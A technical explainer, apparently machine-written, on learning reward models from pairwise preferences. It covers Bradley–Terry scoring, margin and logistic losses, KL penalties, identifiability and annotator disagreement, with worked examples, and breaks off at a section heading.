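# Learning a reward from pairwise preferences: margin losses, rankings and whether the learner can beat its teacher

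## Rewards, comparisons and margins: the terms and the training process

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine-learning system from judgements that one thing is better than another. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns higher rewards. A programmer ordinarily writes the rule that produces the rewards, but in the preference-based kind a second model learns the rule from comparisons. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and Anthropic, Meta and others have used for their own language models.

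### Reward, policy and trajectory

A *reward* is a number assigned to an action in a given situation, called a *state*. A *policy* chooses actions and is defined by the probability it gives, in each state, to every available action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from running a policy for a while.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. "Turn the heater on below 70" is a policy, and the sequence of temperatures and heater actions over an afternoon is a trajectory. The goal of training is to find the policy whose trajectories collect the most reward.

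A language model is a simpler case of the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there, with one score for the answer and no next state. A robot can take a step that earns nothing and still end up somewhere good, so the reward for a step can differ from how good the step is overall. For a language model the two are the same, because no later rewards follow the answer.

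The thermostat's reward takes one line of code, but rewards for most tasks people care about are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer could write an approximate rule in terms of the robot's sensors, but training would often produce behaviour that satisfies the rule without doing what the programmer wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead learned the reward from people. People can give *pointwise feedback* by rating one item on its own, or make a *pairwise comparison* between two items. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons, which they found easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning.

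### From comparisons to a trained policy

The 2017 system ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two short clips from the resulting trajectories and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model, a neural network that gives a score to each step, adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far.

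The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model supplied the rest of the feedback, which is its practical purpose, since reinforcement learning needs far more scores than any person could give.

For language models, the steps usually come one after another. Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the canonical recipe. It starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates about 10,000 good answers. Next, people compare answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a copy of the model learns from those comparisons to score answers. Finally, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The textbook *Deep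 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this pipeline as standard, although Lambert points out that RLHF is now one stage among several. In mathematics and programming, for instance, developers also train on rewards from automatic checks of the answer.

The last step normally includes a brake. A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and its scores are least trustworthy for answers unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy π then maximizes

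reward(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

on average over prompts x and the answers y that it writes, where π₀ is the policy before this stage of training. The number β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one leaves it free to chase the score.

Two shortcuts skip parts of the sequence. *Best-of-N* samples N answers, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one, without changing the policy. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one.

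### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a score to comparisons requires some assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone in this field uses the same one, from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item i has a positive "worth" w(i), and

P(i preferred to j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

Reward models work with the logarithm of the worth, r(i) = log w(i), which can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w(i) then gives

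P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies on the scale, and Christiano and colleagues set the average of their learned rewards to zero. Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the *logistic loss*.

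*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry later found it independently. One of the derivations in the paper, from I. J. Good in 1955, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. On a log scale the odds add, and they can do so for every trio only if each item has a single number and the log-odds between two items are the difference between their numbers.

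Bradley came to the problem from taste testing, where there is no natural measuring instrument and judges tire quickly if they face many samples at once. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) returns to a small example from the 1952 paper, in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data showed no clear difference between the diets because a single scale of worth averaged out the tasters' disagreement, which the statistical test detected. Reward models that pool the choices of many annotators have the same problem. Bradley reports that, in his experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer data well, and that where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

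For language models the assumption has to carry more weight. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of conditions under which it holds. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. (With a normal distribution one gets the rival model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, and in practice the two give very similar results.)

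They also point out that reward models have few comparisons per answer to learn from. In a public arena where people compare chatbots, 130 models had played 1.7 million matches, an average of more than 26,000 each. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to score the answer from its own results, so the network has to infer the score from features the answer shares with others. The reward model therefore predicts scores, and it can be wrong about answers no one has judged.

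It is also unclear what people compare when they watch behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, instead favour the view that people judge *regret*, the reward lost by not acting optimally. They describe a task in which the agent loses one point per step, and two clips that are each two steps long, so both lose two points. In one clip every step is optimal, so its regret is 0, while the moves in the other leave the agent 4 points worse off than the best ones would have. The clips tie on total reward, but most viewers would presumably prefer the one with no regret.

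### Three answers and two reward models

Regret can also measure a reward model, as the true reward lost by following the model's choice instead of the best one. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order. Neither measure has to agree with how close the model's scores are to the true rewards.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 3, 2 and 0. Two reward models, Q and R, score them as follows.

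| | True reward | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Answer B | 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Answer C | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Total squared error | – | 8.65 | 0.61 |
| Pairs in the right order | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Top-scored answer | – | A | B |
| Regret | – | 0 | 1 |

R has a much lower squared error than Q. Its scores are never off by more than 0.6, whereas Q gives a worthless answer a score of 2.8. But generating all three answers and keeping the one with the highest score selects A using Q's scores and B using R's, because R's small errors reverse the order of A and B.

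The example is contrived and does not show that Q is a good model. Q scores A only 0.1 above the runner-up, so a slightly larger error would have made it choose the wrong answer. If Q's scores are read as Bradley–Terry scores, they imply a 55% chance that a judge prefers A to C, while the true rewards imply 95%. Ranking accuracy is also limited because it counts every misranked pair equally, though which pairs a model gets wrong can matter more than how many. A model that swapped only B and C would get two of the three pairs right, the same as R, but it would choose A and have no regret.

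### Score gap and margin

The *score gap* is the preferred item's score minus the rejected item's score. For A against C, the gap is 0.2 under Q and 2.4 under R. For A against B, it is 0.1 under Q and −0.1 under R, so R wrongly scores B above A.

A *margin* is a score gap that the designer writes into the training loss, as distinct from the gap the model produces, which changes during training. A *hinge loss* is a penalty that shrinks as the model's gap grows and stops once the gap reaches the margin. With a hinge loss and a margin of 1, Q gets a penalty on all three pairs even though it orders them correctly, because its gaps are all below 1. R gets a penalty only on A against B. The designer can use one margin for all pairs or set it pair by pair, for example making it wider where the judge called one answer much better.

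Many papers, including *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025), use "margin" for the score gap itself. That paper describes the loss in IPO, a relative of DPO, as the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target of 1. The target is a margin in this report's sense. So a claim that a method "increases the margin" may mean either that the trained model has a wider score gap between good and bad answers or that someone set a larger target.

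### Who the teacher is

"Teacher" is just as slippery. A teacher supplies the training signal, and there are at least three ways to do that.

A **judge** compares items, as the people watching clips did in the 2017 experiments. Judging is often easier than doing the task, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. With about an hour of feedback, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. The learner easily beat its judge at performing the task, since few contractors could have steered that robot through a backflip. A more demanding test is whether the learned reward ranks items better than the judge does. That can happen when the judge's mistakes are random, because fitting many comparisons averages them out. Christiano and colleagues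 allowed for a 10% chance of a random response. It is much harder to see how the learned reward could rank better if the judge consistently prefers the wrong thing, since the reward model will learn that preference too.

A **demonstrator** performs a task, and the resulting trajectories are the training signal. Each trajectory earned some true reward, and the learner beats the demonstrator by earning more. Plain imitation is meant only to match the demonstrations, so a method for beating the demonstrator needs extra information, such as a ranking of the trajectories from worse to better.

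A **generator** is a model that writes the data. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, took much of its roughly one million instruction examples from stronger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The learner beats a generator if it scores higher on the same test. Comparisons may help it do so, because even when two answers are too weak to be worth copying, they still show which direction is better if one is less weak than the other.

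One model can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a language model may write two answers and then judge them. A learner could come to write better answers than that model while still being worse at judging them.

### Three questions

- **When is the right order enough?** Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the ranking of the true reward, because its purpose is to identify good answers. For best-of-N that is plainly right, and Q is the better model to use. A policy under a KL penalty is a harder case. There the size of each gap counts against the price β, and gaps as small as Q's may hardly move the policy.
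- **What does a margin encode?** It might stand for how much better the preferred answer is or for how sure the judge was. It might also be no more than a safety distance that the designer chose because it worked.
- **Can the learner beat its teacher?** The answer depends on whether the teacher judged, demonstrated or generated the data, and on whether its errors were the kind that more comparisons can average out.

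## Proofs: what the order of actions settles and what it leaves open

Picking the action with the highest score depends only on the order of the scores. Let h be any strictly increasing function, such as cubing. Then h(r(a)) > h(r(b)) exactly when r(a) > r(b), so replacing every score r with h(r) leaves the same action on top. A *greedy* policy, which always takes the top-scored action, therefore behaves the same under r and h(r). Best-of-N also selects the same answer from any given N samples, so its probability of returning each answer is unchanged.

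The three answers from the previous section have true rewards A = 3, B = 2 and C = 0. Model Q scores them 3, 2.9 and 2.8, and model R scores them 2.4, 2.5 and 0. Suppose a language model writes each answer a third of the time, and we draw four samples and keep the one with the highest score. With Q's scores, we keep A unless none of the four samples is A, so we get A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%. The average true reward is 2.78, the same as if we had selected on the true rewards themselves. With R's scores, the percentages for A and B swap, and the average true reward is 2.16.

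### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues rest their case for alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model on this fact. They ask a reward model to be *order consistent*: for any two prompt–answer pairs,

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0,

where r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one. The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. A reward model that meets this condition everywhere equals h(r) for some strictly increasing h. It doesn't have to predict how often judges will prefer one answer to another, so an ordinary classifier trained to predict winners can do the job.

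Nobody observes the true order, only the choices of judges. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge is right with a probability that rises with the true gap and never drops below one half. They prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with such judges must order most pairs correctly. But the guarantee is weak. With both error parameters set to 0.05, the model must match the judges on at least 99.75% of pairs, and the judges must be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees only that the model orders about 75% of pairs correctly.

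The premise also cannot be met in practice. No reward model can match judges on new pairs more often than the judges are right, so the theorem applies only to judges who err on at most one pair in 400. In Sun and colleagues' own illustration, judges comparing two answers from the same language model label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly. A simpler argument covers judges like these if they are right more than half the time on every pair. With unlimited comparisons, the ordering that agrees with them most often is then the true one.

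Order consistency also requires more than choosing an answer does. It covers pairs from different prompts, so the model has to rank answers to one prompt against answers to another. Adding 100 to every score for a single prompt violates the condition, but greedy choice and best-of-N still pick the same answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt wouldn't reveal the change.

Sun and colleagues do recommend comparing answers across prompts, but for a different reason. A model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and judges make more mistakes on close pairs. They prove that mixing prompts makes the labels more accurate on average, under fairly mild assumptions about how quality varies. The proof also assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap in quality, so a judge would have to compare a sonnet with a tax calculation as accurately as two sonnets separated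 by the same gap.

### Lotteries and sequences

Order stops being enough once something averages the scores or adds them up.

When an option's outcome depends on chance, its value is the average over the possible outcomes. Getting B for certain is worth 2, and an even chance of A or C is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so B is better. If A were worth 10 instead, the order would still be A, B, C, but the gamble would be worth 5 and beat B. Model Q has the order right but scores B and the gamble equally, at 2.9. Model R has A and B the wrong way round but still scores B above the gamble, by 2.5 to 1.2, which is correct under the original values.

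A robot faces gambles like this whenever an action can turn out in more than one way. Only a small subset of increasing functions is safe to apply here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a classical result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that preferences between gambles stay the same when all utilities are multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added, but not under any other change.

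The rewards in a sequence are added up, so a change that keeps the order of individual rewards may not keep the order of paths. A path with step rewards of 3 and 0 beats a path with 1 and 1, by a total of 3 to 2. If we take the square root of every reward, the second path wins by 2 to 1.73. Even adding a constant to every reward can change the order if paths differ in length. A robot that finishes a job in two steps for a total of 3 does better than one that takes five steps and collects 2.5. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, the slower robot leads by 7.5 to 5.

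Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe, because it multiplies every total too. So is *potential-based shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with 0 for states where the task ends, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Whatever a state's Φ adds on arrival, it takes away again on departure. The total for a complete trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(start), whichever route the agent takes. Skalse and colleagues credit Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with the proof, in 1999, that shaping always preserves the optimal policies.

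Shaping can change the order of the step rewards. In the two-path example with no discounting, if Φ is 0 at the start, −3 at the halfway state on the first path and 1 at the halfway state on the second, the rewards 3, 0 become 0, 3 and the rewards 1, 1 become 2, 0. The totals are still 3 and 2, but the first step's reward is now larger on the worse path. So in a sequential task, having the immediate rewards in the right order is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well.

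The actions must be ranked correctly by *long-run value*, which is everything the agent earns from taking an action and then playing as well as possible. A policy that always picks an action with the highest long-run value is optimal. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to the reward keep the same policies optimal in a fixed environment. The new reward can give the states any values, as long as the actions that were best in each state have a long-run value equal to the state's new value and all other actions have a lower one, by any amount.

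### The KL penalty

A KL penalty weighs the scores against a quantity on a scale of its own. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

After training, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its score over β. With a uniform starting policy and β = 1, training on Q's scores gives A 37% of the time, B 33% and C 30%. The average true reward is 1.77, barely above the untrained policy's 1.67. Training on R's scores gives 46%, 50% and 4%, for an average of 2.37, and training on the true reward gives an average of 2.64. R's policy still does better than Q's after subtracting each policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, by 2.11 to 1.76.

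So the reward model with the correct order does worse than the one with a mistake in its order, mostly because of scale. The average true rewards below show this, all starting from the uniform policy.

| Scores used | Best of 4 | Penalty, β = 1 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | KL budget of 0.385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.78 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 2.64 |
| Model Q | 2.78 | 1.77 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Model R | 2.16 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.44 |

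Dividing β by 10 has the same effect as multiplying every score by 10, and either change puts Q ahead of R. So positive scaling, which preserved the order of gambles and sequences, can change the order under a penalty of fixed weight. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rescaling the reward changes policies of this exponential form, while shaping it does not.

In the last column, the developer limits how far the policy may move instead of penalizing movement. The limit is 0.385, the distance the policy moves under the true reward at β = 1, and the policy moves that far in whichever direction scores best. The overall scale of the reward then has no effect, and Q does almost as well as the true reward. The relative sizes of the gaps still matter. A model that put A on top but scored B only slightly above C would get 2.52.

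Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion in a much larger setting. They model the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and ask how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K. If each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, then the gain is at most

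σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They also construct policies whose gain grows at the same rate. The bound is the same whether the judge never errs, in which case the data contain only the order of the actions, or errs according to the Bradley–Terry model. So in this setting, having only the order reduces the gain by at most a constant factor.

That result does weigh against the three-answer example, but it depends on the set-up. The construction compares every answer in a chosen set with every other one. Because all the rewards come from a single bell curve, an answer's place in a long ranking nearly determines its reward. If a few answers were catastrophic and the rest about equally good, we could infer much less about an answer's reward from its place in the ranking. These results are also about where optimization ends up, and the size of the gaps can affect how fast training gets there.

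### What comparisons can identify

If the gaps matter, it is worth asking whether comparisons contain them. That depends on the judge's mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model the formula runs backwards: if P is the share of the time a judge prefers i to j, then

r(i) − r(j) = log(P / (1 − P)).

Over many comparisons, a judge who errs this way reveals that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and 3 higher than C's. A judge who never errs always prefers A to both, and would produce identical data if A's true reward were 10.

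Skalse and colleagues prove how much comparisons of trajectories can reveal about the reward. If the judge's errors are logistic and the comparisons are unlimited, they determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including the zero point if the judge compares clips of different lengths. With clips of equal length, a constant added to every step cancels out. If the judge never errs, the comparisons determine the reward at best up to a positive scale factor. In some environments, any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero also fits.

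This is called *partial identifiability*. Several reward functions fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. The data are still good enough for a given purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. Error-free comparisons are therefore enough to pick the best answer to a prompt, but they don't always determine the optimal policy when the environment involves chance, as the gamble between A and C shows.

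Oddly, a fallible judge is more informative than a perfect one, but this advantage depends on knowing the exact shape of the error curve. Suppose one answer beats another in 73% of comparisons, while a second pair splits 99.9% to 0.1%. On the logistic curve, the reward gap in the second pair is 6.9 times the gap in the first. On the normal curve, which fits ordinary data about as well, it is 5.0 times. The advantage also depends on seeing the same pair many times, which preference datasets rarely allow.

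*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) raises a deeper objection. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one. About the same percentage will prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the two gaps in quality as equal, because it relies on the error rate, which measures how easy it is to see which answer is better. That can differ from how much better the answer is.

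### Advantage mistaken for reward

Comparisons may also reveal the gaps in something other than the reward. A chess coach who ranks a queen sacrifice first among the available moves is judging where the moves lead, not claiming that losing a queen earns points.

Knox and colleagues think people judge clips by regret, and they work out what the standard method learns if so. The *optimal advantage* of an action is its long-run value minus the long-run value of the best action in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the others, and a clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign flipped. If judges choose by regret, with logistic errors, then the scores that fit their choices are advantages. A developer who assumes that judges add up rewards will mistake those scores for rewards.

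With exact advantages, this mistake does little harm. No action scores above 0, so an agent can collect at most 0, and only by taking a best action every time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward. (Advantages are the true reward after shaping, with each state's Φ set to the value of the state.) The mistake mainly wastes effort, because the developer runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm to plan ahead when taking the top-scored action in each state would already be optimal.

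Learned advantages are never quite exact. If errors push the best action's score slightly above 0 in some states, a loop can have a positive total, and a policy that maximizes the sum of scores may repeat it indefinitely. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the comparison. Taking the top-scored action in each state avoids the problem, because that choice depends only on how the actions in that state are ranked.

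Advantages also transfer poorly when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot learned from people who ranked "walk to the lift" above "take the stairs". If the lift breaks down, the learned advantages still favour the lift, whereas a reward for delivering the parcel would let the robot work out a new route. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data depend on the reward only through long-run values, and rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, then the learned reward can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed.

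The distinction between rewards and advantages hardly matters for a language model that gives one answer and stops. The advantages of A, B and C are 0, −1 and −3, which are the true rewards minus 3. The distinction matters in a conversation with several turns, because a reply may be good because it sets up a better one later. Developers commonly train on each reply as though the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this ignores the future if the scores are rewards, but makes sense if they are advantages, which already take the future into account.

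### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's main result concerns a developer who must choose between whole language models. In their illustration, one model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other gives slightly better answers on two different prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first is better overall.

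Their impossibility proof uses two developers who agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would supply identical comparisons but want different models. Any method that uses only comparisons has to give both developers the same model, so it fails one of them. Putting all answers to all prompts in a single correct order, as order consistency requires, wouldn't solve this. It would show that the corrected medical answer is better than the faulty one, but not whether that improvement outweighs two small ones elsewhere.

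The proof assumes that the developer must make trade-offs. If a model could give the best answer to every prompt, it would satisfy both developers, and the order of actions would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked a DPO run on 100 held-out comparisons, and 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start. This suggests a trade-off, although a higher loss on a comparison doesn't necessarily mean that the model now writes a worse answer.

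As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which labellers reported took roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. They then changed DPO so that the gap between two scores has to match the stated amount. They first tested this method on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. It favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

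With full training the results were less clear. The two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often on held-out pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). The new method did better when pairs were weighted by stated payment (56.7% to 52.8%), but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because weighting by payment is close to grading the method on its own training target. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style (55.6% to 66.7%). No money changed hands, and people may name amounts they wouldn't pay. The impossibility proof is solid where its assumptions hold, but whether willingness to pay is a good way round it is much less settled.

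### People who disagree

Whitfill and Slocum deliberately consider only one set of preferences, the developer's. Strength of preference raises a separate problem when many judges want different things.

Suppose two users get a utility of 0.1 from answer X and 0 from Y, while a third gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. Y has the higher average utility, 0.33 compared with 0.07. But if everyone always chooses the answer they like more, X wins two out of three comparisons.

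Errors can help here as well. Suppose each user chooses X with a probability given by the logistic function of k times the difference in utility, so that a higher k means fewer errors. At k = 1, X wins only 44% of comparisons, because the two users with a weak preference choose almost at random, and the pooled data correctly favour Y. At k = 20, X wins 59%, and the data wrongly favour X.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

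(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

however many users there are. That is 1.08 at k = 1, about 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10.

This happens because the logistic curve bends. If the chance of choosing X rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, averaging everyone's choices would give the average difference. Because the curve flattens out, a very strong preference moves the average by less than it should. Two populations with different best answers can therefore produce the same win rates. Repeated comparisons from one person would be enough to recover that person's utilities (up to a constant), but a single comparison from each of a million strangers isn't enough to identify the best answer for them as a group.

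Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in average win rate, and Gölz and colleagues show that it reaches the limit as the data grow. Standard RLHF fits one Bradley–Terry model to everybody. Even with no restriction on how far the policy moves, its distortion is at least about k for firm choices, which is twice the limit. With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

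These are worst cases, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows when distortion is lower. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the policy is free to give it, comparisons alone bring the distortion close to 1. More generally, distortion falls as the group's best common choice gets closer to what its members would have picked for themselves. Strength of preference therefore matters most where people disagree about the top answer.

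Brodkey and colleagues use this by giving different groups different answers. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on a single simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. The method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and groups that don't predict preferences won't help.

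### Preferences that go in circles

All of this assumes that the comparisons reflect underlying scores, but sometimes there are no such scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who judges a robot's behaviour on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose there are three options, ranked as follows:

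| | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Z | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

X beats Y on position and speed, Y beats Z on position and stability, and Z beats X on speed and stability. No set of scores can fit these choices, because X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three options the same score. It therefore predicts that either option in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, although this judge always chooses the same one.

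A single score can fail without any cycle. Colaço Carr and colleagues write M(a, c) for how strongly a judge prefers a to c, and show that differences in reward can reproduce these strengths only if

M(a, c) = M(a, b) + M(b, c)

for every three options. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and a to c all equally strongly has a perfectly good ranking, but no rewards whose differences match the strengths.

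They drop the score and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, the same idea as in Nash learning. For X, Y and Z, the answer is to choose each a third of the time, because any fixed choice loses to one of the others, while this mixture breaks even against everything. With an ordinary reward function, by contrast, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, at least under the conditions they study. They prove that an unbeaten policy always exists under those conditions, can base its choices on the current state alone, and can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

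Cycles can also arise when every individual is consistent. If one person ranks the options X, Y, Z, a second Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, and a dataset that pools many annotators can contain it. One option may still have the highest average utility, for instance X if the first person cares a great deal about getting it and the other two hardly mind, but we can't tell that from the votes alone.

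## Mathematical analysis: how margin losses turn a comparison into a score gap

A judge who prefers A to B gives the order of two items but no distance between them. The distance comes from the training loss. For each comparison, the loss is a penalty that depends on the score gap

g = r(winner) − r(loser),

and training adjusts the scores until no further change would lower the total penalty. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can therefore agree on the order of every pair and still have very different gaps, simply because their developers chose different losses.

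### Three losses

With m for the margin, the three penalties that matter most here are:

- Hinge loss: max(0, m − g)
- Logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−g))
- Logistic loss with a margin: log(1 + e^(−(g − m)))

Many published methods use one of these losses under another name. Gaikwad analysed 33 preference-learning methods and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to the same logistic loss on the score gap.

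The gradient of the loss determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. If every item has a score of its own, one step of gradient descent raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to

- 1 while g is below m, and 0 once it is above (hinge);
- 1 / (1 + e^g) (logistic);
- 1 / (1 + e^(g − m)) (logistic with a margin).

With a margin of 1, the losses and pushes are as follows.

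| Score gap | Hinge loss | Push | Logistic loss | Push | Logistic loss with margin | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The hinge push stops abruptly at the margin, while the logistic push fades gradually as the gap grows. The logistic push equals the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the outcome that didn't happen, so an unlikely result moves the scores a lot and a likely one hardly moves them. Subtracting a margin of 1 from the gap in the logistic loss makes the push 0.5 when the winner already scores 1 higher, the same push that the plain logistic loss gives when the two scores are equal.

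### One pair and a 70% majority

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, and let g now be A's score minus B's. The average loss is 0.7 times the loss at g plus 0.3 times the loss at −g. The gap that minimizes this average is where the majority's push toward a higher g balances the minority's push toward a lower one.

Under the logistic loss, that means

0.7 / (1 + e^g) = 0.3 / (1 + e^(−g)),

which gives e^g = 7/3 and a gap of 0.85. This is the log-odds of the majority, the same formula that recovers reward gaps from a judge's error rate.

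Under the hinge loss, the average loss is 1 − 0.4g when the gap g is between −1 and 1, so widening the gap lowers it. Beyond 1, the majority's comparisons add no loss but the minority's still do, and the average rises as 0.3(1 + g). The average is therefore lowest when the gap is exactly 1. A different majority size changes the 0.4 and the 0.3 but not the best gap.

Subtracting a margin of 1 from the logistic loss moves its best gap from 0.85 to 1.43. Other majorities give these gaps:

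| Judges who prefer A | Hinge | Logistic | Logistic with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.20 | 3.10 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 | 5.59 |
| 100% | 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The hinge gap shows only which side had the majority, while the logistic gap also lets us recover the percentage. When the logistic loss includes a margin, a larger gap still means a larger majority, but the usual formula no longer converts the gap into a percentage. For example, reading 1.43 as a Bradley–Terry gap would lead to the wrong conclusion that 81% of judges prefer A.

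The margin adds nearly its full value to the score gap when the judges almost agree and very little when they are split, because it favours whichever item won each comparison. For the 30% of judges who prefer B, the margin favours B, which cancels most of the effect.

Even the logistic gap measures only how much judges agree, which may not match how much better the preferred answer is, as Whitfill and Slocum's spelling-mistake example shows. Some developers of language models set a wider margin for some pairs. The extra information this requires has to come from the designer or from a further question to the judge, because a plain comparison doesn't contain it.

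### A margin needs a scale

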